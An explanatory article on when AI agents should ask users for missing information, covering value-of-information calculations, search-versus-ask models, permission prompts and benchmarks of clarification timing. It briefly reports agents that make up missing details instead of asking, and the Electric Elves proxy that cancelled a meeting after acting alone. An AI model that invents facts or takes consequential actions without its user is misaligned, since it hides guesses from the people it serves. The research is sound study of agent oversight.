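# When AI agents should ask: human input on underspecified tasks, and how asking is measured as oversight

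## What is an underspecified task, and what does it mean for an agent to ask?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions over many steps towards a user's goal. It can search files, run code, send email or buy things. A task is underspecified when something the agent needs to know to do what the user wants is missing, ambiguous or contradictory in the instructions, as is often the case. Each such item is an information gap. An agent that meets a gap can guess, look for the answer, or stop and ask a person. Researchers have studied this choice since the 1990s, at first mainly because bad guesses and needless questions both waste people's time. More recently, it has also become a safety concern. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes stops that an agent initiates as an important kind of oversight.

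*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on errands across simulated shopping, music and email apps. In one example, a user writes "return the shirt I bought last week". The instruction looks complete until the agent opens the order history and finds several shirts from that week. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), focuses on gaps like this one, which come to light only after the agent has started work.

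The agent can guess, for example by picking the more recent shirt and filing the return. With no other information, it will be right about half the time, and when it is right, nobody will find out that it guessed. Chen and colleagues found that some agents guessed because they never noticed a problem with the request, while others noticed and made up the missing detail.

The agent can search for the answer. An email to a friend about a collar that is too tight might make it unnecessary to ask the user, though the agent cannot know beforehand whether such an email exists. It can also ask, naming the two shirts so that the user only has to pick one. Or it can do the parts that do not depend on the answer, such as looking up the shop's return deadline. A sensible assistant might combine these by searching for a minute, asking about whatever is still unclear, and doing the rest while it waits.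 An agent over-asks when it asks an unnecessary question and under-asks when it fails to ask a necessary one.

Whether an agent can ask depends on both the model and its harness, the software that supplies context, runs the model's tool calls and determines how it can reach the user. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes the harness as controlling what the model sees, which tools it may call and when execution may stop. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) adds the permissions that limit what an agent may do without human confirmation, and notes that developers now train frontier models using particular harnesses. Testing an agent therefore means testing the harness and model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says.

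When an agent fails to ask, the fault may lie in the model or in the tools it was given. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user questions through a tool called AskUserQuestion. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent cannot ask clarifying questions if a developer restricts it to a list of tools that omits this one. Subagents, the helper agents that the main agent starts for part of a job, do not have the tool.

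### What can be missing

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted gaps by the kind of information missing. They examined which kinds of missing information made agents fail or diverge in 33 simulated office tasks, and settled on four categories.

| Content of the gap | What is unclear | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as finished | "Write the summary": of what, for whom, how long? |
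| Constraint | The limits, thresholds or method | "Book a reasonable flight": up to what price? |
| Input | The file, data source or system to use | "Use the latest dataset": which one, and where is it? |
| Context | The background needed to read the words correctly | "Send the report to the team": which team, by email or chat? |

These categories can overlap. The shirt example might be an input gap, since the agent does not know which item to act on, or a context gap, since Pu and colleagues classify unclear references as context gaps.

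Trinh and colleagues instead sort underspecified tasks by form. Information is missing when a user asks about "quick pit stops" in a motor-racing database without saying how short a stop must be. A request is ambiguous when it has several workable readings, as with "countries in the Middle East", which includes different countries for different users. Instructions are contradictory when they cannot all be satisfied, as when a user requests statistics on northern California schools but then names southern California ones. Contradiction is a slightly odd kind of underspecification because the instructions contain too much, but they do lack a rule for which statement takes priority.

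The two schemes can be combined, since the same kind of content can be underspecified in different forms. "Quick pit stops" is a missing constraint, while two different deadlines in the same brief would be a contradictory one. Content suggests where the agent might find the answer, and so whether a search is worth trying first. Form matters more for how to word the question. A missing value calls for an open question, and an ambiguity calls for a choice between readings. With a contradiction, the agent has to show the user both statements and ask which one applies.

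Papers define "underspecification" differently. Pu and colleagues use the word only for tasks that lack critical information, and classify requests with several valid interpretations as semantic ambiguity. Chen and colleagues apply it to the shirt example, where either reading is valid. The wider sense is more useful for agents because they face the same choice between guessing, searching and asking in both cases.

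Both schemes come from tests in which researchers deliberately remove or blur part of a complete task. The agent's questions usually go to a simulated user, a language model that plays the user and is given the withheld facts. The simulated user that Pu and colleagues built answers only questions about what they removed, and leaves everything else to the agent's best judgement. The researchers also need a full-information run, in which the agent attempts the complete task, to show what it can do. If the agent passes with full information and fails without it, the failure is unlikely to come from a lack of skill at the underlying work.

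Scores are often reported as pass@3, the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of three attempts. This is a generous measure. An agent with a 75% chance of success on each independent attempt has a pass@3 of about 98%, but Anthropic calculates that it would succeed on all three attempts only about 42% of the time.

### How control comes back to a person

A clarification question is one the agent chooses to ask the user to get missing information. It is only one of the ways a running agent and a person come back into contact. Suppose the user also wants the same shirt in a larger size.

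| Kind of hand-back | In the shirt case | Who or what sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification question | Which of the two shirts should go back? | The agent, on noticing a gap |
| Report that the task cannot be done | The larger size is out of stock | The agent, on finding an obstacle |
| Approval request | The replacement now costs more; go ahead? | The agent, on judging that a known action needs a yes |
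| Permission prompt | The agent is about to place an order; allow it? | A rule in the harness, whatever the agent thinks |
| Interruption | Stop, I meant the other one | The user |

Like a question, a report that the task cannot be done should prompt the user to revise the goal. The user might take a different size, ask for a refund or decide to keep the shirt. In some of the cases that Chen and colleagues describe, the user sets the condition for an approval request in advance, for instance by telling the agent to check before buying if the price has gone up. Nothing enforces that rule, so the agent still has to notice the new price and remember the instruction.

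The harness enforces permission prompts. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes rules that allow an action, deny it, or require the user's confirmation every time. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so an ask rule triggers a prompt even when a more specific allow rule also matches. An instruction in the model's prompt can change what the model tries to do, but not what Claude Code allows.

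Clarification questions and permission requests can look much alike to the user. Anthropic explains that in applications developers build on Claude Code's software kit, both pause the run and arrive through the same function. But the model writes a clarification question along with its options, so the user learns that there is something to decide, while a permission prompt shows an action the agent has already chosen. A user who approves a request to return the white shirt may never learn that there was also a blue one.

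For oversight, the important difference is who decides to consult the person. Clarification questions, reports of failure and approval requests all depend on the model noticing a problem and judging it worth raising, so an agent that is confidently wrong will raise nothing. A permission prompt has the advantage of not depending on the agent's doubts, but it appears only for the kinds of action that somebody thought to put in a rule, which would not include choosing the wrong shirt.

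The harness also controls whether a question reaches the user. Claude Code has a mode that skips ordinary permission prompts, but Anthropic lists the agent's own questions among the exceptions. The "dontAsk" mode denies every prompt, including the agent's questions. In "auto" mode, according to Anthropic, a classifier reviews actions in place of the user, so actions are checked without necessarily involving a person.

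With interruption, the user decides when to step in, and has to be watching to do so. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions in Claude Code, and the most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. The agent could presumably have asked about some of those gaps first. When the agent stopped on its own, 35% of the stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% to get approval before acting.

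### From meeting schedulers to long-running agents

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out twelve principles for interfaces in which the user and the software work together and either can take the next step. One is that a system unsure of the user's intentions should be able to start a dialogue about them, while taking into account that it may bother the user needlessly. When the user opened a message in the Outlook email program, the paper's example system, LookOut, estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. Depending on that estimate and on the benefits and drawbacks of each option, it did nothing, asked, or drafted the appointment. If the user ignored the question, LookOut withdrew it after a while. A needless question was a nuisance, but it was about the message the user had open.

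In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) studied agents whose users were often elsewhere. They defined adjustable autonomy as an agent varying its own independence and handing control of a decision to someone else, typically its user, in key situations. Their system, Electric Elves, ran for more than six months in a research group at the University of Southern California. Each member had a software proxy, called Friday, that could reschedule meetings, order meals and volunteer its user to give a talk.

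An early version of Friday, an agent that acted on its user's behalf, learned from users' answers which decisions to hand over to them. After handing one over, it waited indefinitely for a reply, while colleagues sat in the meeting room without hearing from the absent member's Friday. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted alone, and this led to what they call dramatic failures. One Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its user had not replied in time. Another delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, correctly applying a rule it had learned.

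To address this, Scerri and colleagues had the agent plan a sequence of moves in advance. It might ask the user and, if no answer came, delay the meeting to allow more time for a reply, ask again, and only then decide for itself. Some users also wanted certain decisions always to come to them, whatever the agent's calculations recommended, so the researchers added constraints that guaranteed this. The distinction between an agent choosing to consult someone and a rule requiring it to do so therefore already existed in 2002, for much the same reason as today.

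With language-model agents, users are again absent while the work is done, now on a larger scale. Pu and colleagues define a long-horizon workflow as a task of dozens to hundreds of sequential actions during which a person is available to help, but asking has drawbacks. The person has to switch context, the work stops until they reply, and too many questions erode their trust in the agent. But many turns in Claude Code are short enough for the user to wait through. A turn is the stretch of work before the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user, and in early 2026 Anthropic reported a median of around 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile was much longer, and rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

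Because few people watch a screen for 45 minutes, Anthropic's software lets a request for input stay pending indefinitely, according to the company's documentation. If a reply is slow, developers can shut the process down and resume the saved session later. They can also have the software send a Slack message, an email or a push notification when Claude is waiting for approval. The person who gets that message has probably turned to other work and has to recall what the agent was doing before giving a useful answer.

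## When is it better to ask than to guess, search or carry on?

An agent should ask when guessing would cause more trouble, on average, than asking. Suppose an agent writing a quarterly sales report does not know whether the user means calendar quarters or the company's fiscal quarters, but thinks calendar quarters are 80% likely. If it guesses calendar quarters and is wrong, somebody will spend 60 minutes redoing the report. Guessing would therefore waste 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes on average, while a question would take 5 minutes of the user's time, so the agent should ask.

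If p is the chance of a wrong guess, L the time a wrong guess wastes and c the time a question takes, the agent should ask when p × L is greater than c. The break-even probability is therefore c / L. If a question takes five minutes and a wrong guess wastes an hour, this is 5/60, or about 8.3%, so the agent should ask unless it is at least 92% sure. If a wrong guess would waste an eight-hour day, the break-even probability falls to about 1%. If it would waste only 10 minutes, the break-even probability rises to 50%, and an agent choosing the likelier of two options would never have a reason to ask.

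The 12 minutes in the example are the value of information, meaning how much better the expected outcome becomes if the agent learns a fact before acting. Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, set out the idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966). Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned it into a procedure for language-model agents. The agent lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. It works out which action has the best expected outcome on those probabilities. Then, for each question it might ask, it imagines the possible answers, updates the probabilities after each one, and works out the best action again:

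value of a question = (best expected outcome after the answer, averaged over the possible answers) − (best expected outcome now)

The agent subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's value, then asks the user the question with the highest net value. If no question has a positive net value, it acts.

On this definition, a question has no value if the answer would not change what the agent does. If the company's fiscal year runs from January to December, the agent has no reason to ask whether the user meant fiscal or calendar quarters, however unsure it is, because they are the same. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) criticises methods that choose whichever question most reduces uncertainty about the user's intent, because that question may be irrelevant to the task.

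### Stakes, unreliable answers and later corrections

A common alternative is for the agent to keep asking until its confidence passes a threshold, such as 90%, regardless of the stakes. Dong and colleagues compared the two approaches in guessing games where each yes-or-no question took 0.05 points off the score. Naming the right animal earned 1 point, and diagnosing a patient correctly earned 10.

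In one animal game, the agent using the value of information stopped after eight questions, when it was only 55% confident in its guess, an alpaca, because another question was no longer worth asking. An agent waiting for 90% confidence would have asked nine more questions and given the same correct answer. In one medical game, the agent reached 90% confidence after nine questions, but its leading diagnosis, irritable bowel syndrome, was wrong. The estimated value of asking was still 0.70 points, so the agent asked four more questions and changed its diagnosis to constipation.

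The simple rule also assumes that the answer is right, but users can misread a question or misremember a fact. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on agents that learn their users' preferences, formalizes this by adding the answer's error rate to the penalty for asking. If the user in the report example has a 5% chance of answering wrongly, the expected rework adds 3 minutes to the 5-minute question, so the break-even probability rises from 8.3% to 13.3%.

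The loss from a wrong guess depends on what happens afterwards. If the user is going to read a draft anyway and can fix the quarters with one remark, a wrong guess may waste only a few minutes. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues account for this in a method called REVOIR, which compares asking before acting with acting and then being corrected, and subtracts the user's effort from both. REVOIR builds on assistance games, which model an agent that serves a person without knowing exactly what they want. The off-switch game uses the same setting.

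Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, both when the agent's first answer ended the conversation and when a simulated user could correct it. With a small Llama model, REVOIR needed fewer clarifications (questions and corrections combined) when corrections were possible, while the other methods needed more. Extra reasoning alone did not produce the same judgement about when to ask. With reasoning effort set above "low", GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions and seemed to use the extra effort to compose a better answer.

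Guessing first is safe only if the user notices a mistake in time to undo it. In the main version of this test, the simulated user had a definite goal and corrected any answer that didn't meet it. Someone skimming a sales report might not notice that it covers the wrong quarters, and a correction does little good once the report has gone to investors.

### How well can an agent estimate these numbers?

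In Dong and colleagues' method, the language model supplies its own probabilities and predicts how the user would answer. The method matched or beat the best manually tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task, model and penalty per question, but it did badly when the penalty was high. In the guessing games with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 points per question, against 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.10, it scored 1.38, against 2.28 for a simple confidence threshold. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0.

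An agent following this rule asks only when it expects to gain, so if its estimates were accurate, it should do at least as well on average as one that never asks. The loss when questions carried a high penalty therefore suggests that the model overestimated their value. Dong and colleagues found that the models' confidence was less accurate in medical diagnosis, which accounted for most of the points, than in guessing animals.

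Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, found a similar weakness when they adapted the method to customer service and online shopping. Their version asked a question if the answer was expected to raise the probability of the most likely interpretation by more than a fixed amount. Across eight models, its average reward was 47.4 out of 100, compared with 49.4 for agents that could ask freely, and it took up slightly more of the user's attention. The attention score counts each question and adds a penalty if it is hard to read or not worth asking.

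Simply limiting the number of questions saved much more attention. Limits of one, two and three questions per task cut the attention score by 73%, 52% and 36%, and agents kept between 86% and 94% of their reward. However, agents earned much of that reward without asking anything. The limits preserved 49%, 71% and 80% of the additional reward that came from asking. Whether a limit is worthwhile depends on how much the user values their attention, and Zhang and colleagues put the break-even point at about two points of reward per unit of attention.

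In a follow-up with three GPT models, the researchers gave the adapted method the same limits. It asked about as many questions as agents given only a limit, but scored 4.5 points lower. This is evidence against the model's estimates more than against the rule itself. The adapted method measured uncertainty without considering the stakes, and in the original run its estimates of a question's value did not correlate with a separate model's ratings, which had agreed with human annotators about 90% of the time.

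The burden a question places on the user is also hard to estimate. Dong and colleagues applied the same penalty to every question, and acknowledge that this simplifies the effort involved. Zhang and colleagues asked two annotators to compare conversations with equal numbers of questions. When the annotators found one conversation more tiring, it was the one whose questions were less worth asking in 74% of cases. Question length predicted their choice little better than chance. A needless question therefore seems to burden the user more than a useful one, even before any approval fatigue sets in.

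### Searching before asking

The agent may be able to find the answer itself. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled an agent that lacks one requirement, such as the longest delivery time a purchasing manager will accept. The requirement is somewhere in the company's records with probability p. If it is there, each search finds it with probability α. If it is not, every search fails. Each failure makes it more likely that the answer is missing from the records, and after k failures the chance that the next search succeeds is:

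q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / [1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ]

The numerator is the probability that the records contain the answer, the first k searches miss it, and the next one finds it. The denominator is the probability that the first k searches fail, whether or not the records contain the answer.

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search succeeds with probability 0.30. After one failure the chance falls to 0.21, and after two to 0.14. Suppose a search takes one minute, a question takes 5 minutes as before, and the agent's time counts as much as the user's. The first search saves 0.30 × 5 = 1.5 minutes on average and the second saves about 1.07, both more than the minute a search takes. The third would save only 0.68. The agent should therefore search up to twice and ask if both searches fail, which takes 4.45 minutes on average instead of the 5 minutes for asking immediately.

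Wang and colleagues also include the time spent waiting for a reply. Their model divides time into periods, and the person has some probability of being available in each one. It assigns separate penalties to delay, searching, notifying the person and getting an answer. An agent can keep searching after asking, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

For an agent with nothing else to do, the best policy has two thresholds: the number of failed searches after which it should ask, and the number after which it should stop searching while its question waits. In the researchers' example, the person is available half the time. The penalty is 1 for each period of delay, 1 for an answer and 0.1 for a search. A successful search while the question is waiting avoids the penalties for the answer and an expected two periods of delay, a total of 3.

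| Failed searches | Chance the records hold the answer | Chance the next search succeeds | Expected saving from it | Search again while waiting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.30 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 1 | 43% | 0.21 | 0.64 | Yes |
| 2 | 27% | 0.14 | 0.41 | Yes |
| 3 | 16% | 0.08 | 0.24 | Yes |
| 4 | 9% | 0.04 | 0.13 | Yes |
| 5 | 4% | 0.02 | 0.07 | No |

When the agent should ask depends on the penalty for notifying the person. If the penalty is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask immediately and search while it waits. At a penalty of 3 it should ask after one failed search, and at 8 after three. At 60 it should search six times before asking, one more than it would with a question already waiting, because a late success could still make the notification unnecessary.

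### Carrying on with other work

Wang and colleagues showed that an agent can have more reason to ask when it still has other work to do, even though it could keep busy while it looks for the answer. Suppose one search establishes whether the records contain the answer, and there is a 50% chance they do. The person is again available half the time, and the penalties are 0.1 for a search and 1 each for delay, notification and an answer.

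If the agent has nothing else to do, searching first costs 3.10 on average and asking first costs 3.30. With one period of other work left, searching first costs 3.60 and asking first costs 3.55, so the agent should ask first. The person can answer while the agent works, whereas searching takes time away from that work. The probability that the person answers a question rises from 50% to 75%.

The result depends on the agent being able to withdraw its question. If asking meant giving up the search, the agent with work left would do better to search first. Letting it withdraw questions therefore lowers the total cost but gives the person more questions to answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that the number of questions alone is a poor measure of how well an agent uses someone's attention. When they allowed repeated searches, one more unit of other work also raised the expected number of human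 answers in at least 88% of the settings they examined.

This model doesn't include guessing as an option, so it suits tasks where acting on an assumption would be unacceptable. It also assumes that whatever the agent finds is correct. But a delivery limit from last year's order, for example, may no longer apply, and an agent that relies on it without checking is unknowingly guessing.

### Several agents sharing one person

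When several agents work for the same person, each question can delay the answers to others. Wang and colleagues proved that no score computed from one task at a time can always rank the waiting questions in the best order. This includes scores based on how urgent a task is and how likely the agent is to find the answer alone.

The counterexample has three tasks and a person who can answer one question per period. Task A is urgent, with a delay cost of 4 per period, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer with a single search. Task B has a delay cost of 1, and its agent has a 10% chance of finding the answer that way. Task C has a delay cost of 0.5, and only the person knows the answer. The table gives the expected total cost depending on which question the person answers first.

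| Tasks | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

With only A and B, the person should answer A first, since making B wait does little harm. Adding C reverses that order, even though A and B haven't changed. Answering A first would then probably leave both B and C waiting. It is better to answer B while A's agent searches, because that search will probably succeed and leave the person free for C.

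Finding the best plan for many tasks at once takes too much computation, so Wang and colleagues proposed an approximation, the Pairwise Coordination Policy. It calculates a penalty for each task as if that task had the person to itself, and then for each pair of tasks sharing the person. The sharing penalty is the pair's penalty minus the two single-task penalties. Suppose two agents can do nothing until the person answers, each period of delay adds 4 to one task's penalty and 1 to the other's, and the person is available half the time. Sharing makes the less urgent task wait two more periods on average, so the sharing penalty is 2. The policy adds up the single-task and sharing penalties to estimate the total for the remaining work, and in each period it picks the plan with the lowest sum of immediate and estimated future penalties.

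The researchers tested the policy on 864 synthetic cases, each with three or four tasks. Its cost was 0.07% above the lowest possible on average, and 1.87% above in the worst case. The policy's cost was 18% lower than that of always asking about the most urgent task, 31% lower than that of asking in random order, and 29% lower than that of searching once before each question.

Most of this advantage came from planning each task well. A policy that did this but ignored that the tasks shared one person had only about 1% higher costs on average. Sharing mattered more as the number of tasks grew, and with 48 tasks the pairwise policy's costs were 12% lower than those of the policy that ignored it. But the pairwise policy requires an accurate estimate of how often the person is available. When the researchers underestimated availability by 0.2, the policy that ignored sharing did slightly better.

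They also ran a case study in which language-model agents handled purchases. Each agent had to choose from four suppliers the cheapest one that could deliver in time, without knowing the time limit. A search returned six documents that might contain the limit, and a scripted person gave the right answer when asked. The tasks came in sets of four, with ten sets in each of four settings.

The pairwise policy had the lowest average cost in every setting, although it tied with two other policies when the person was always available and searching was expensive. Its largest saving compared with ignoring the other agents came when the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, averaging 11% with a standard deviation of 27% across only ten sets. The agents made no mistakes and correctly recognised whether each packet contained the time limit, so the case study tested the scheduling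 of questions but provides little evidence of how it would work with agents that misread records or people who give poor answers.

### How the value of an answer changes during a run

During a long task, a wrong guess does more harm as the agent builds on it, but carrying on for a while can also reveal whether the agent needs help. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes handing a decision to an expert as an optimal-stopping problem, because waiting may bring useful evidence but the agent may do something irreversible in the meantime. An agent that asks a clarifying question faces much the same trade-off, although it keeps control of the task.

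Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much an answer helps at different points in a run. They took 84 underspecified versions of tasks from Pu and colleagues' collection and supplied the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected run. They estimated the length of each run from full-information runs of the same task by the same model. The agents could not ask questions. The information arrived as a user message, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format", whether or not the agent had noticed the gap. For comparison, the researchers also ran each task with full information from the start and without the missing information.

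The tasks came from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas has short tool-use tasks of 6 to 20 actions, TheAgentCompany simulates office work, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real software. Four models attempted the MCP-Atlas tasks, and three attempted the others. The table gives pass@3 for the most informative results. Its last column counts pairs of a task version and a model, so the same task can be counted more than once.

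| Benchmark and missing information | Full information | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | No answer | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 18 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 28 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 21 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 24 |
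| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 31 |

On MCP-Atlas, an answer about the goal was worth almost as much 10% of the way through the task as at the start, then lost value quickly. Answers about inputs were worth less to begin with and lost value more gradually. Gulati and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the work depends on the missing fact. In one task, the user wanted CSV data for a spreadsheet, but agents without an answer produced JSON, a format meant for programs. By halfway, two of the three models in the example had to discard three to five actions. An agent missing an input, such as which database table to use, will explore the database and may find the right table or narrow down the options.

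The paper's abstract overstates how much value answers lose when they arrive late. According to the abstract, goal answers lose nearly all their value after 10% of the run, with pass@3 falling to the level of no answer. In the full results, a goal answer at 30% on MCP-Atlas still gave a pass@3 of 0.50, compared with 0.40 for no answer, and the advantage disappeared only at 70%. According to the abstract, any answer after the midpoint also leaves the agent worse off than never asking, but on SWE-Bench Pro, late answers helped with every kind of missing information. Even at 90%, supplying a missing constraint gave 0.68, compared with 0.56 for no answer.

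These differences rest on small samples. With 18 pairs, an improvement from 0.40 to 0.50 is about two more successes. For late answers about constraints, the difference is about four in 31. In the researchers' significance tests, answers were clearly better than no answer only when they supplied a missing goal or constraint in tasks that usually fail without it, and only when they came within the first 30% of the run. The fall from 0.78 to 0.50 is the strongest sign in the table that delay matters, but the 10% mark there came after only one or two actions.

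The experiment could detect little in other settings. On TheAgentCompany, agents rarely succeeded even with full information, and answers about the goal made no measurable difference whenever they were given. For constraints on MCP-Atlas, pass@3 was 0.12 both with full information and with no answer, so there was no benefit that timing could change.

Late answers also waste work. One measure of this is how many actions the agent took before the answer that did not appear in the full-information run. On TheAgentCompany, these made up none of the actions before an answer that came 10% of the way through the run, and 22% of those before an answer that came at 90%. On SWE-Bench Pro, the average rose from 0.7 actions to 10.4. These figures are upper limits on wasted work, because some of the actions may have taught the agent something useful.

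Gulati and colleagues recommend that agents confirm the goal within their first few actions and ask about inputs before the halfway point. That seems sensible for gaps the agent can see early. But the agent returning a shirt could not have known to ask which one until it opened the order history and found several. In such cases, an agent can only look early at whatever might reveal a gap, and ask before it relies on an assumption.

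The researchers ran 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany with a question tool available to find out when models ask on their own. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its 100 sessions, on average 43% of the way through the run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, although the researchers had warned the models in the prompt that critical information might be missing and told them to use the tool to get it. Newer models have since replaced all three.

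The researchers conclude that the models asked about goals much too late. That conclusion relies on the other two benchmarks, because answering a question about goals made no measurable difference on TheAgentCompany, even early on. GPT-5.2 asked sooner and more often than Claude there but succeeded in only 3% of its sessions, compared with Claude's 11%, though the models differ in too many other ways to attribute this gap to their questions.

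## How does an agent detect a gap and hand control back to a person?

An agent can decide whether to ask a question only after it notices that information is missing. Developers have tried several ways to help agents notice, from a line in the prompt to statistical tests of how many options remain open. All of these methods miss some gaps, and most also lead agents to ask unnecessary questions.

### Telling the model to look for gaps

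The simplest method is to tell the model that it may ask. In their tests, Pu and colleagues told the agent in the system prompt that it could ask for clarification but did not have to. This method needs no training or extra computation, and it works with any model a developer can access.

With prompting alone, models ask too few questions. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several detection methods on 419 underspecified programming tasks and 80 complete ones. Each underspecified task came with a list of the questions a programmer would need answered, and an agent could ask up to five questions per task. When GPT-5.5 was only prompted, 59% of its questions matched one on the list, but they covered only 15% of the listed questions.

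A model's low confidence may be a poor guide to whether the request is incomplete. A shopping agent might report low confidence because the shop sells 40 similar shirts, in which case it should look more carefully, or because the user never gave a size, in which case it should ask. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) therefore had the model report its confidence in the next action at every step, along with a score from 0 to 1 for how incomplete the request seemed. If that score reached a set threshold, the software replaced the chosen action with a request for clarification.

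Matsnev tested this on shopping and household simulations in which half the tasks were deliberately underspecified. The score was F1, which is high only if the agent asks on most of the underspecified tasks and on few of the others. Averaged over five models, F1 on the household tasks was 73% higher with the two numbers than with a single confidence number, and 36% higher than with a version that also kept a record of the agent's past confidence. But the model reports both numbers itself, and Matsnev lists overconfidence as a main limitation of every method of this kind.

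A developer can also train a separate classifier. The coding assistant in *Curiosity by Design* (2025) uses one to sort requests into clear and unclear before writing any code, and a second trained model writes the clarifying question. Such a classifier receives only the opening request. It would probably label "return the shirt I bought last week" clear, because the ambiguity is in the order history.

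### A second agent that watches the first

When one agent both repairs code and checks its instructions for gaps, the two jobs compete. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) gave them to different agents. The main agent explores and edits the code. An intent agent reads the record of the main agent's actions, reviews its proposed next steps, and calls for a question when it finds something missing.

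They tested the design on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues, after removing important details from the issues. Both agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in OpenHands, an open-source harness. The pair solved 69.40% of the tasks, compared with 61.20% for a single agent that could also ask. An agent given the complete issues solved 70.80%, according to a summary that accompanied the paper.

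The blog post *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026) reports further figures from a June revision of the paper. Agents with full information solved 70.40% of tasks, while agents that lacked details and could not ask solved 54.80%, a loss of 15.6 points. The single agent recovered about 41% of that loss by asking, and the pair about 94%.

The pair was also selective, asking on 68.8% of tasks, with about three questions on each. It solved 76.92% of the rest, almost the same as the 77.56% for agents that had no way to ask, so those tasks seem not to have needed a question. With another model, Kimi K2.6, the pair asked on 87% of tasks, with nearly nine questions on each. It asked 3.6 times as many questions overall, but its success rate was the same, at 69.40%. The design makes the agent more likely to ask, but the underlying model still determines how many of the questions are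 worth the user's time.

The advantage shrank in the comparison by Fang and colleagues. Averaged over four models, adding an intent agent raised the share of listed questions found from 19% to 24%, but lowered the share of asked questions that matched the list from 42% to 33%. The tasks were short programming requirements instead of whole code repositories, so the second agent had less of a record to read. It also ran on the same model as the first agent, so it probably shared many of the same assumptions.

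### Sampling several solutions

If a request has two readings, a model that attempts it several times may produce both. ClarifyGPT, a method from 2024, therefore generates several programs from the same request, runs them on the same inputs, and asks a question when their outputs differ.

In the test by Fang and colleagues, comparing the outputs of several attempted programs found 28% of the listed questions, more than either prompting or the intent agent. It found 37% with GPT-5-mini and 18% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only 17% of the questions it asked were on the list, and programs can differ because one of them has a bug rather than because the task is unclear. The opposite error is harder to see. If every attempt makes the same wrong assumption, the outputs agree and the agent doesn't ask about it.

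Fang and colleagues built CONTRA to separate ambiguity from bugs. It starts with the question instead of the disagreement:

1. The model lists many candidate questions, and writes two plausible answers to each.
2. It drops questions that have nothing to do with what the program must do, and questions that the request already answers. To drop one as answered, it has to quote the text that answers it.
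3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second, and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs.
4. It takes an output as settled if at least two of the three programs agree on it. It keeps the question only if the two answers lead to different settled outputs on at least one input.
5. It asks the surviving questions one at a time, and after each reply checks which of the others still need asking.

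The fourth step applies the rule that a question has no value if the answer would not change what the agent does. CONTRA found 38% of the listed questions, and 45% of the questions it asked were on the list. Both figures were the best of the four methods, but CONTRA still missed most of the listed questions. In a test with GPT-5-mini, removing the program comparison lowered the share of its questions that were on the list from 36% to 28%, but raised the share of listed questions it found from 35% to 39%. The comparison therefore removes some good questions along with the bad ones. The scoring also counts a sensible question as bad if it is not on the benchmark's list.

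The method needs six programs for every candidate question, and the agent must be able to try out the options safely and compare the outcomes. This works for a function that sorts a list, but not for an email, because the agent cannot send six versions to find out which differences matter.

### Calculating over the parameters of a tool

When an agent acts through tools, many gaps are blanks in a tool call. To return a shirt, for example, it might need an order number and a refund method. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) calculates the value of a question over these blanks and their possible entries, using the expected value of perfect information. This is the value-of-information rule with the assumption that the answer will settle the matter completely.

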